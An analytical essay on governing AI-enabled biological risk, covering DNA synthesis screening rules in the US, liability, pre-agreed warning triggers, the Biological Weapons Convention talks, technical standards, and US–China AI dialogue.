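*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of sellers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the sellers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen seller would be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who tried three sellers at random would have at least one order caught about 98% of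 the time (1 − 0.28³), so reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them.

This calculation assumes that the buyer cannot tell which sellers are lax. If the buyer can, the 80% who screen offer little protection, so Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to avoid revealing which sellers might let an order through. That would be hard to combine with publishing all test results. A law covering every seller would reduce the need for secrecy.

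### The June letter and the November rules

In June 2026 the heads of rival AI companies asked Congress for such a law. *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the signatories, and Semafor adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. Dozens of specialists in the life sciences and national security also signed, as did the DNA sellers Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies.

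The signatories warned that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept malicious people from obtaining biological weapons. They asked Congress to require sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders and keep sales records so that investigators could trace the material.

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act early in 2026. It would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers, with exemptions for products that are clearly harmless. There is also a bill in the House, but Congress had passed neither by the time the White House acted on its own.

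On 5 November the White House issued a national policy on synthesis screening, 15 months after the deadline set by Trump's executive order on biological research. Anyone with federal funding for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesis machines, from certified suppliers. The rules will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how the rules differ from the 2024 framework and what NTI wants Congress to add.

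| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | NTI's request to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases covered** | By researchers with federal funding | By researchers with federal funding | All purchases from sellers in the US market |
| **Proof that a seller complies** | Its own declaration | Screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also tests suppliers | Binding rules from the Commerce Department; testing by NIST |
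| **Suspicious orders** | Seller reports them | Verified screeners also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI | Not specified |
| **Records** | At least three years | At least eight years | Not specified |
| **Benchtop machines** | Controls on sale | New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited offline use | Manufacturers covered for every customer |

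A researcher who violates the policy can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal grants for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. False claims of compliance may also be punishable under the law against defrauding the government.

Specialists gave the policy qualified praise, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, although some of its key terms remained vague and biosafety officers would have much more to do. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that laboratories already own many benchtop machines, which the policy does not cover. It encourages manufacturers to buy back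 or replace old machines but does not require them to.

The largest gap is private research, because a company, laboratory or individual without federal money can still buy from a seller that doesn't screen. Sellers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those that serve only private customers have little reason to start. A later administration could also weaken the policy without asking Congress. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. A new Congress begins in January, so lawmakers will have to reintroduce the legislation unless they pass it before then.

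### Whether AI developers are shifting the burden

The June letter could easily be read as an attempt by AI companies to shift the burden of regulation onto others. The companies say that their own products may help people make biological weapons, but they ask Congress to regulate the companies that sell DNA. The sellers, their customers and university biosafety offices would bear most of the cost. As reported, the letter included no request for new duties on AI developers.

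Supporters reply that screening is effective and restricts little. It does not depend on any AI model's safeguards, and most customers would notice only an identity check because their orders contain nothing of concern. An AI model that refuses too often can interrupt a scientist at every step of ordinary work, but screening happens only when someone orders physical material. Some sellers also signed the letter, which makes it harder to argue that AI companies were simply passing the cost to an unwilling industry.

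The sellers' support carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists this among the policy's main challenges. Large companies that already screen could benefit from requirements that small competitors struggle to afford. NIST's independent tests would reduce this danger if the standards measured how well a seller detects dangerous orders rather than how much it spends.

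The reply justifies screening, but developers still have duties of their own. In 2024, Bloomfield and colleagues strongly supported mandatory screening but rejected the view that controls on turning digital designs into physical material would be enough. Skilled people can obtain or alter genetic material without buying the finished sequence. An AI model could also help with laboratory work after the purchase, when screening no longer applies.

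AI companies could respond to the suspicion by supporting legal duties for both the AI and DNA synthesis industries. Screening would cost AI companies nothing directly and might let them relax some filters, since a harmful answer matters less if the person cannot get the materials. Relaxing filters in exchange for screening would be reasonable only after screening covered private buyers and NIST had shown that it worked.

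### Triggers agreed in advance

Laws on testing and screening leave open what a government should do when it learns that a model may be dangerous. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes choosing the warning signs and the responses in advance. The idea comes from his time in government. In 2023, H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi advised waiting, because officials had agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency, and hospital data showed no unusual rise in cases.

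For AI, he names three triggers:

| Trigger | What Panjabi wants in place |
|---|---|
| A person without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert | Independent evaluators who attack models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems |
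| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA sellers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

Panjabi chose events that would show AI helping someone move from knowledge to physical work. A model answering a dangerous question would not count. This avoids panic over every new benchmark score, and it would have given officials a firmer guide than the informal talks over Claude Fable. Companies set their own capability thresholds, but the government would choose these triggers, so a developer could not revise them when they became inconvenient.

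The actions in the right-hand column are less satisfactory. In the influenza case, the trigger would have led to an immediate briefing for the president and decisions about spending billions of dollars on vaccines and treatments. For AI, most of Panjabi's actions are preparations that officials would need before they could notice the trigger. Evaluators would have to be hired before they could discover that novices are getting expert help, and work on watermarks would have to start well before someone orders a dangerous AI-designed sequence.

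The proposal could be improved by separating the preparations, which should begin now, from the response. For example, if two independent trials found that a model doubled beginners' success at certain laboratory tasks, a named agency might have 14 days to decide whether to limit the model to vetted users. If the agency missed the deadline, the limit would apply automatically. These numbers are invented, but a usable trigger needs this much detail. It also needs an agency that can do the work, and the American testing centre has no permanent head and little money.

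The second trigger is the closest to usable because, under the November policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities, who could investigate whether AI was involved. The other two depend on uplift trials, which take months and may give ambiguous results, as the 2025 laboratory trial did. A government might have to act without conclusive evidence, as companies do when they cannot rule out a capability.

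### The case for liability

Liability would let courts make developers pay for harm that their models help cause, without requiring a regulator to know in advance which safeguards work. Companies know their own models best, and the threat of damages gives them a reason to look for weaknesses that no official has thought of. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L. Under this test, a company that skips a precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L.

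This approach works poorly for pandemics because the damage could exceed everything a company owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs $500 million and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion pandemic by one in 10,000. It is worth $1 billion to society (0.0001 × $10 trillion), twice what it costs. But a company with $1 trillion in assets can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $100 million in expected damages (0.0001 × $1 trillion). A company that cared only about its own losses would not pay for it.

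Victims would also have difficulty proving their case. Investigators often struggle to establish how an outbreak began, and the victims would have to show that a particular model made a difference. The developer could blame the attacker or argue that the same information was available elsewhere. If the model had open weights, the attacker might have run it privately and left no record with the developer.

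SecureBio suggests that the US government require independent biological evaluations for any model it buys or deploys. It also suggests encouraging testing by giving developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models and fix the problems found. Virginia is studying a related scheme in which companies could volunteer for checks by independent expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

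This could produce useful evidence before any harm occurs, which ordinary lawsuits cannot do. But the protection would have to depend on demanding tests, and evaluators have not agreed on what counts as a sufficient test of biological safeguards. If the tests were weak, a company could qualify while giving up very little, and would then lose one of its main legal reasons to be careful. The safest version would protect only developers that disclosed their test results to the government, kept their safeguards working after release and reported failures promptly.

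In November 2026 the White House task force on AI urged agencies to give companies at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility if they report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same approach might encourage AI companies to report biological misuse sooner. It would make sense to protect a company from punishment for reporting, but not from responsibility for ignoring a danger it had already found.

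## Turning principles into international norms

The November policy on DNA purchases applies to scientists with American federal funding, and the EU's AI Act applies to developers who offer models in Europe. Neither can stop a developer or DNA seller elsewhere from serving the rest of the world. The principles would have to become international norms to prevent a pandemic, meaning shared expectations about how governments, companies and scientists behave. Some norms are set by treaty, while others hold because people want to protect their professional reputations or keep their customers.

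### How a lax country can undo the others' work

If nine countries made developers withhold a dangerous model and a developer in a tenth published an equally capable one, people in all ten could download the published model. People can also reach hosted models across borders. The users in Anthropic's five misuse cases all reached Claude from regions the company doesn't serve, in one case through a reseller.

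If a careful DNA seller refuses a buyer, the buyer can try a seller abroad. Reporting the refusal helps only if the report reaches someone who can warn the second seller, which requires an agreed channel between the two countries. A government with strict rules may also relax them if it sees companies or scientists leaving for countries with looser ones.

National rules can still affect developers abroad if the market they cover is large enough. A foreign company that wants European customers has to comply with the AI Act, and it may find it cheaper to use the same safeguards everywhere than to maintain several sets. But market access gives a government no influence over a developer who publishes weights for free and has no business in its territory.

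### What the Biological Weapons Convention forbids

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975. It prohibits the development, production, acquisition, transfer, stockpiling and use of biological and toxin weapons, and 188 countries were party to it in March 2025, according to Global Issues' *Biological weapons ‘must not only be unthinkable but also impossible’* (2025). The treaty bans any biological agent or toxin of a type or quantity that peaceful purposes cannot justify, and it does not list specific organisms. A laboratory may therefore grow a virus to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

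The Biological Weapons Convention's ban depends on purpose, so it covers an agent designed with AI as fully as one found in nature. But an AI model is neither an agent nor a means of delivering one, and the treaty does not mention software. Article IV comes closest to covering AI safeguards. It requires each member to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory. A government could argue that prevention now includes safeguards on AI models, but the article specifies no measures, so another government could disagree without breaking the treaty. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that new measures must cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture and materiel.

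### Why the treaty has no verification system

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or an ally may have a veto. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

The negotiators of the 1970s accepted this weakness partly because they doubted that biological weapons had much military value. Inspection is also difficult, since a weapons programme and a vaccine factory can use the same equipment. In the 1990s members began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the treaty, but the talks stopped in 2001, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts. The United States had rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work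 and commercial secrets.

Researchers are now testing narrower methods. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that VERTIC and King's College London borrowed a technique from nuclear safeguards. They mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, identified what an outsider could observe along each route, and checked which monitoring measures would detect it. The treaty's existing confidence-building measures, annual declarations by members, left important gaps. Two Hamburg universities are working on the secrecy problem by using an AI model to detect when a bacterial strain in a factory differs from the declared one, while protecting the details of the industrial process.

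In September 2025, President Trump pledged at the UN that the United States would lead on enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025, *Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention*). He proposed using AI for verification. Eleven months later, at talks in Geneva, the US delegation raised questions about wording on "legally-binding" arrangements, although a verification system that members can ignore would add little to the treaty.

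### What a scientific advisory mechanism could add

The Geneva talks take place in a working group created by members in 2022. Its most useful product for AI would be a permanent mechanism for scientific advice. The current design combines a group open to all members with a small committee to write reports. Experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The group would report to members every year and could set up temporary working groups on particular subjects.

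A temporary group on AI could give all members a common interpretation of confusing evidence, for example by explaining how models can outperform virologists on written questions yet give beginners little help in a laboratory. It could also try to define a "capability of concern", which none of the six expert texts defined. Governments would be more likely to use a definition that their own nominees had helped to write.

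Speakers at UNIDIR's August meeting agreed that the mechanism should be strictly advisory. It would not test models or inspect companies. Its experts would depend on published results and whatever developers chose to show them, and an annual report could be out of date by the time it appeared. Many AI specialists also have ties to companies. Members agree that experts should declare conflicts of interest, but in August they could not settle what should happen to those who don't.

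The mechanism's reporting powers follow those of the chemical weapons treaty's Scientific Advisory Board, and delegates have debated what "consensus" should mean for its reports, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). If every expert had to agree, a single expert could keep an inconvenient finding about AI out of a report. Speakers at the UNIDIR meeting preferred to record dissent openly, which would let governments see how many experts disagreed and why.

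### The talks in late 2026

By the end of August 2026, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the working group's draft report, including text accepted only in informal meetings. This overstates how close they were to agreement, because any delegation can withdraw its consent if the whole report fails. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports good progress on the scientific mechanism but deep disagreement over transfer controls. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could contribute to weapons.

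The working group decides by consensus, so one objection can block a text. In a hypothetical case where 100 delegations each have a 99% chance of accepting a draft and decide independently, the chance that all of them accept it is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, objections are more concentrated. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, but the United States also held out on several points in August.

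The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group is due to report to a review conference in 2027, and the following one is in 2032. The group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, has therefore suggested finding ways for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about the December session but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

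Some delegates have privately wondered about using another forum if the talks fail. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, is an obvious candidate. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged use under the protocol, and members would not have to balance that advice against demands for technical assistance. But a forum concerned with use would be a poor place to discuss safeguards meant to work long before anyone has a weapon.

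### The Tianjin Guidelines as a precedent

Experts can start a norm without every government's consent. The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines grew out of a Chinese proposal for a scientists' code of conduct under the Biological Weapons Convention. Tianjin University's biosafety centre developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies. The partnership endorsed the final text in 2021. INHR cites the guidelines as a precedent for codes of conduct on AI and biology.

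The academies' endorsement does not make the guidelines binding. They become enforceable when a university writes them into its rules, or when a funder or journal makes compliance a condition of funding or publication. A scientist who breaches them could then lose a grant or a job if a colleague or biosafety officer notices. Where no institution has adopted the guidelines, a scientist who ignores them risks only disapproval.

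Governments were still arguing about the guidelines five years later. In August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the working group's sentence about them. China pointed out that in an earlier draft the group would "endorse" them, and said it could compromise no further than "acknowledge". Iran preferred "take note". Chinese and American experts had developed the guidelines together, but that did not secure the American government's support.

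The same may happen to principles for AI safeguards. The Tianjin centre and Johns Hopkins also endorsed INHR's recommendations, but their endorsements are weak evidence of what the Chinese or US government will accept. Academies could still move faster than diplomats by adopting a short code for people who build biological AI models, with duties specific enough for a university to check, such as reviewing a model's risks before release.

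### Technical standards

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, which sets requirements for producing synthetic genes and checking their quality, including biosecurity screening. National standards bodies vote on ISO standards. Two-thirds of the participating members must support a standard, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against it, so a single country cannot block one the way it can block a decision under the Biological Weapons Convention.

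ISO standards are voluntary until a contract, a funder's purchasing rule or a law requires them. A buyer can then ask for a certificate from an independent auditor. An audit shows that a seller has the right procedures, but not necessarily that they work, so testers also need to place harmless trial orders to see whether the seller notices them.

Small sellers of synthetic DNA may agree with a standard but lack the means to apply it. The Geneva-based International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has developed a free screening tool called the Common Mechanism. According to UNIDIR, this tool and IBBIS's Global DNA Synthesis Map together give sellers an open-source basis for screening across more than 50 regulatory frameworks. Free software reduces how much sellers save by not screening, but staff still have to investigate the matches.

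Synthesis screening is well suited to an ISO standard because sellers already agree on the basic steps. A standard for AI safeguards would have less to build on while evaluators disagree about what their tests prove. ISO takes years to revise a standard, and a fixed list of model tests would be outdated before the next revision. A standard for how to test models and report the results would last longer than one that set a required score.

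### Shared testing by national institutes

Government AI institutes can share methods without waiting for a treaty. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. That month the British and American institutes published the results of joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including tests of its biological abilities. China was not a founding member of the network, but in February 2025 Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

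Each institute decides what to test, and the developer usually decides how much access to give before release. The results bind the developer only if national law or an access agreement attaches consequences to them. Shared testing is still useful because a finding is harder to dismiss when two institutes reach it separately, and a country without its own laboratory can rely on work done elsewhere.

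Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) records a February 2026 panel discussion about India and South-East Asia. One speaker wanted an independent institute with formal links to governments to monitor risk every six months. The institute would share its results with a network of vetted members, restricting more sensitive findings to fewer of them. Another speaker argued that a single authority in Delhi could not oversee all of India's uneven scientific system, and wanted to give more responsibility to biosafety and information-security officers in each institution. The two proposals could work together, because local officers could act on warnings that only a national institute could produce.

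### China's rules and published positions

China regulates biology more strictly than it regulates the biological risks of AI. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, sorts biotechnology research by risk. Only organisations established in China may do high- and medium-risk work, and they must get approval for it or register it. The law would apply to a laboratory that built a dangerous design produced by an AI model, but it was not written to cover the model itself.

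China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, cover services offered to the public in China and deal largely with content, personal data and security assessments. They exempt research and development not offered to the public. A national standards committee has gone further in its AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 and updated in 2025, which lists the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it does not automatically break the law.

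China has long supported a legally binding protocol to verify compliance with the BWC, and it stresses that advanced AI should stay under human control. Its 2025 action plan for global AI governance also emphasises developing countries' access to the technology. The statement by NTI and CACDA is more specific, calling for mandatory synthesis screening and technical guardrails, but CACDA issued it as an association and it does not commit the Chinese government.

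Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of powerful general-purpose models. This fits the aim of wider access but makes human control of those models harder. None of the positions described here specifies a level of biological capability at which a Chinese company would have to withhold its weights.

### Whether the US–China dialogue covers biology

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the talks candid and constructive. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House document uses "super intelligence" in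 place of "AI". The two countries also agreed on a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The published terms do not mention biological misuse. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the White House document does not specify which incidents the channel covers or which agencies will run it. Before the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors. The dialogue itself covers the technology's "risks and benefits", so either side could raise biology but is not required to.

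Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expected the channel to deal with computer incidents, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign systems or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also included deliberate attacks using AI, a category that could include biological attacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

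A threshold for biology would need different triggers, because a hospital notices a cyberattack at once, while a biological project may leave only scattered signs until people fall ill. The two governments could agree to report the theft of weights from a model with dangerous biological capabilities, or evidence that a group is using AI to plan an attack. They share an interest in stopping non-state actors, and neither would have to disclose its biodefence research. Officials would still need to settle these triggers in advance, as Panjabi proposes for the United States.

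### What each route can enforce

| Route | Who decides | What binds | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Endorsement by academies** | Scientific academies | Nothing, unless a university, funder or journal adopts the text | Reports by colleagues or biosafety officers |
| **Technical standards** | National standards bodies, by vote | Contracts, purchasing rules or laws that require the standard | Audits and trial orders |
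| **Shared testing** | Institutes, and developers who grant access | National law or an access agreement | Tests of models the institutes can reach |
| **BWC** | Member states, by consensus | The ban on weapons; scientific advice would not bind | No routine inspections; suspicions raised by other members |
| **US–China dialogue** | The two governments | A political commitment | Each side's own intelligence and company reports |

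A norm on AI safeguards would in one respect be easier to verify than a ban on weapons. Foreign testers can measure how often any publicly sold model refuses requests, and they can examine open weights without the developer's permission. But they cannot see models that a company or army uses internally, and it is hard to prove what a developer left out of its training data. An early agreement should therefore focus on released models and DNA sales, where countries can check each other with little intrusion.

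### Secrecy and rivalry

Government institutes have the same reasons as companies to withhold dangerous test results, and they also risk helping a rival state if they report a failed safeguard. An institute could share only its conclusion, for example that a model has crossed a threshold, and let others run their own tests. This protects the details but works badly for unreleased models, which others cannot test.

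A government may see even a harmless request from a rival for access to its companies' models as an attempt to steal them. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks.

Talks on autonomous weapons, which also operate by consensus, offer a discouraging comparison. In November 2026, after 14 years of discussion, countries agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports. Meyer, who chairs the BWC working group and also represented Brazil at these talks, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

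Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". The record supports this view for a treaty with inspections of AI companies, because states have not managed to agree on inspections even for biological weapons. It gives less reason to reject narrow arrangements. No government gains from a private group's ability to start a pandemic that could reach its own population, whereas armed forces want autonomous weapons for their own use.

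### Developers outside the agreements

An open-weight developer may not belong to any industry body or have any reason to adopt a voluntary norm. Websites that distribute models could refuse to host those that fail an agreed test. This would make those models harder to find, but copies could still circulate elsewhere.

Governments have more influence before a model is released, because they can act through the country where the developer works or the companies that rent computing power to the developer. This is why Chinese participation matters so much for general-purpose models. Biological models are harder to govern because small teams in many countries can train them cheaply. Universities and funders would probably have to set the norms for those teams, with public hosting as a benefit for scientists who comply.

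### The fear of exclusion

Many poorer countries worry mainly that a security norm will become one more reason to deny them technology. Article X of the BWC promises members the fullest possible exchange in biology for peaceful purposes. *BWC Article X* (2025) points out that, without a protocol or supporting institutions, each member interprets this duty for itself. The dispute over transfer controls is about the same promise. Some delegations in Geneva also have only one person, who cannot follow several small-group negotiations at once, so their countries may have little influence on the details.

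A parallel dispute at the World Health Organization shows what these countries want in return for cooperation. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but have yet to finish its annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to share data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. The African Group proposes that states or regions keep control of their data and that manufacturers sign access agreements before using it, as UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports.

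The African proposal and managed access both require the data holder to know who is using the data. Their purposes differ, and a country might grant access to a paying company that a biosecurity expert would question. But the overlap suggests a possible bargain in which poorer countries would accept identity checks on the riskiest data and models, and richer ones would guarantee them vaccines, hosted access and a share in decision-making. Countries with few AI companies have little reason to enforce a norm that offers them only restrictions, and a buyer or developer could evade the norm through a single lax jurisdiction.
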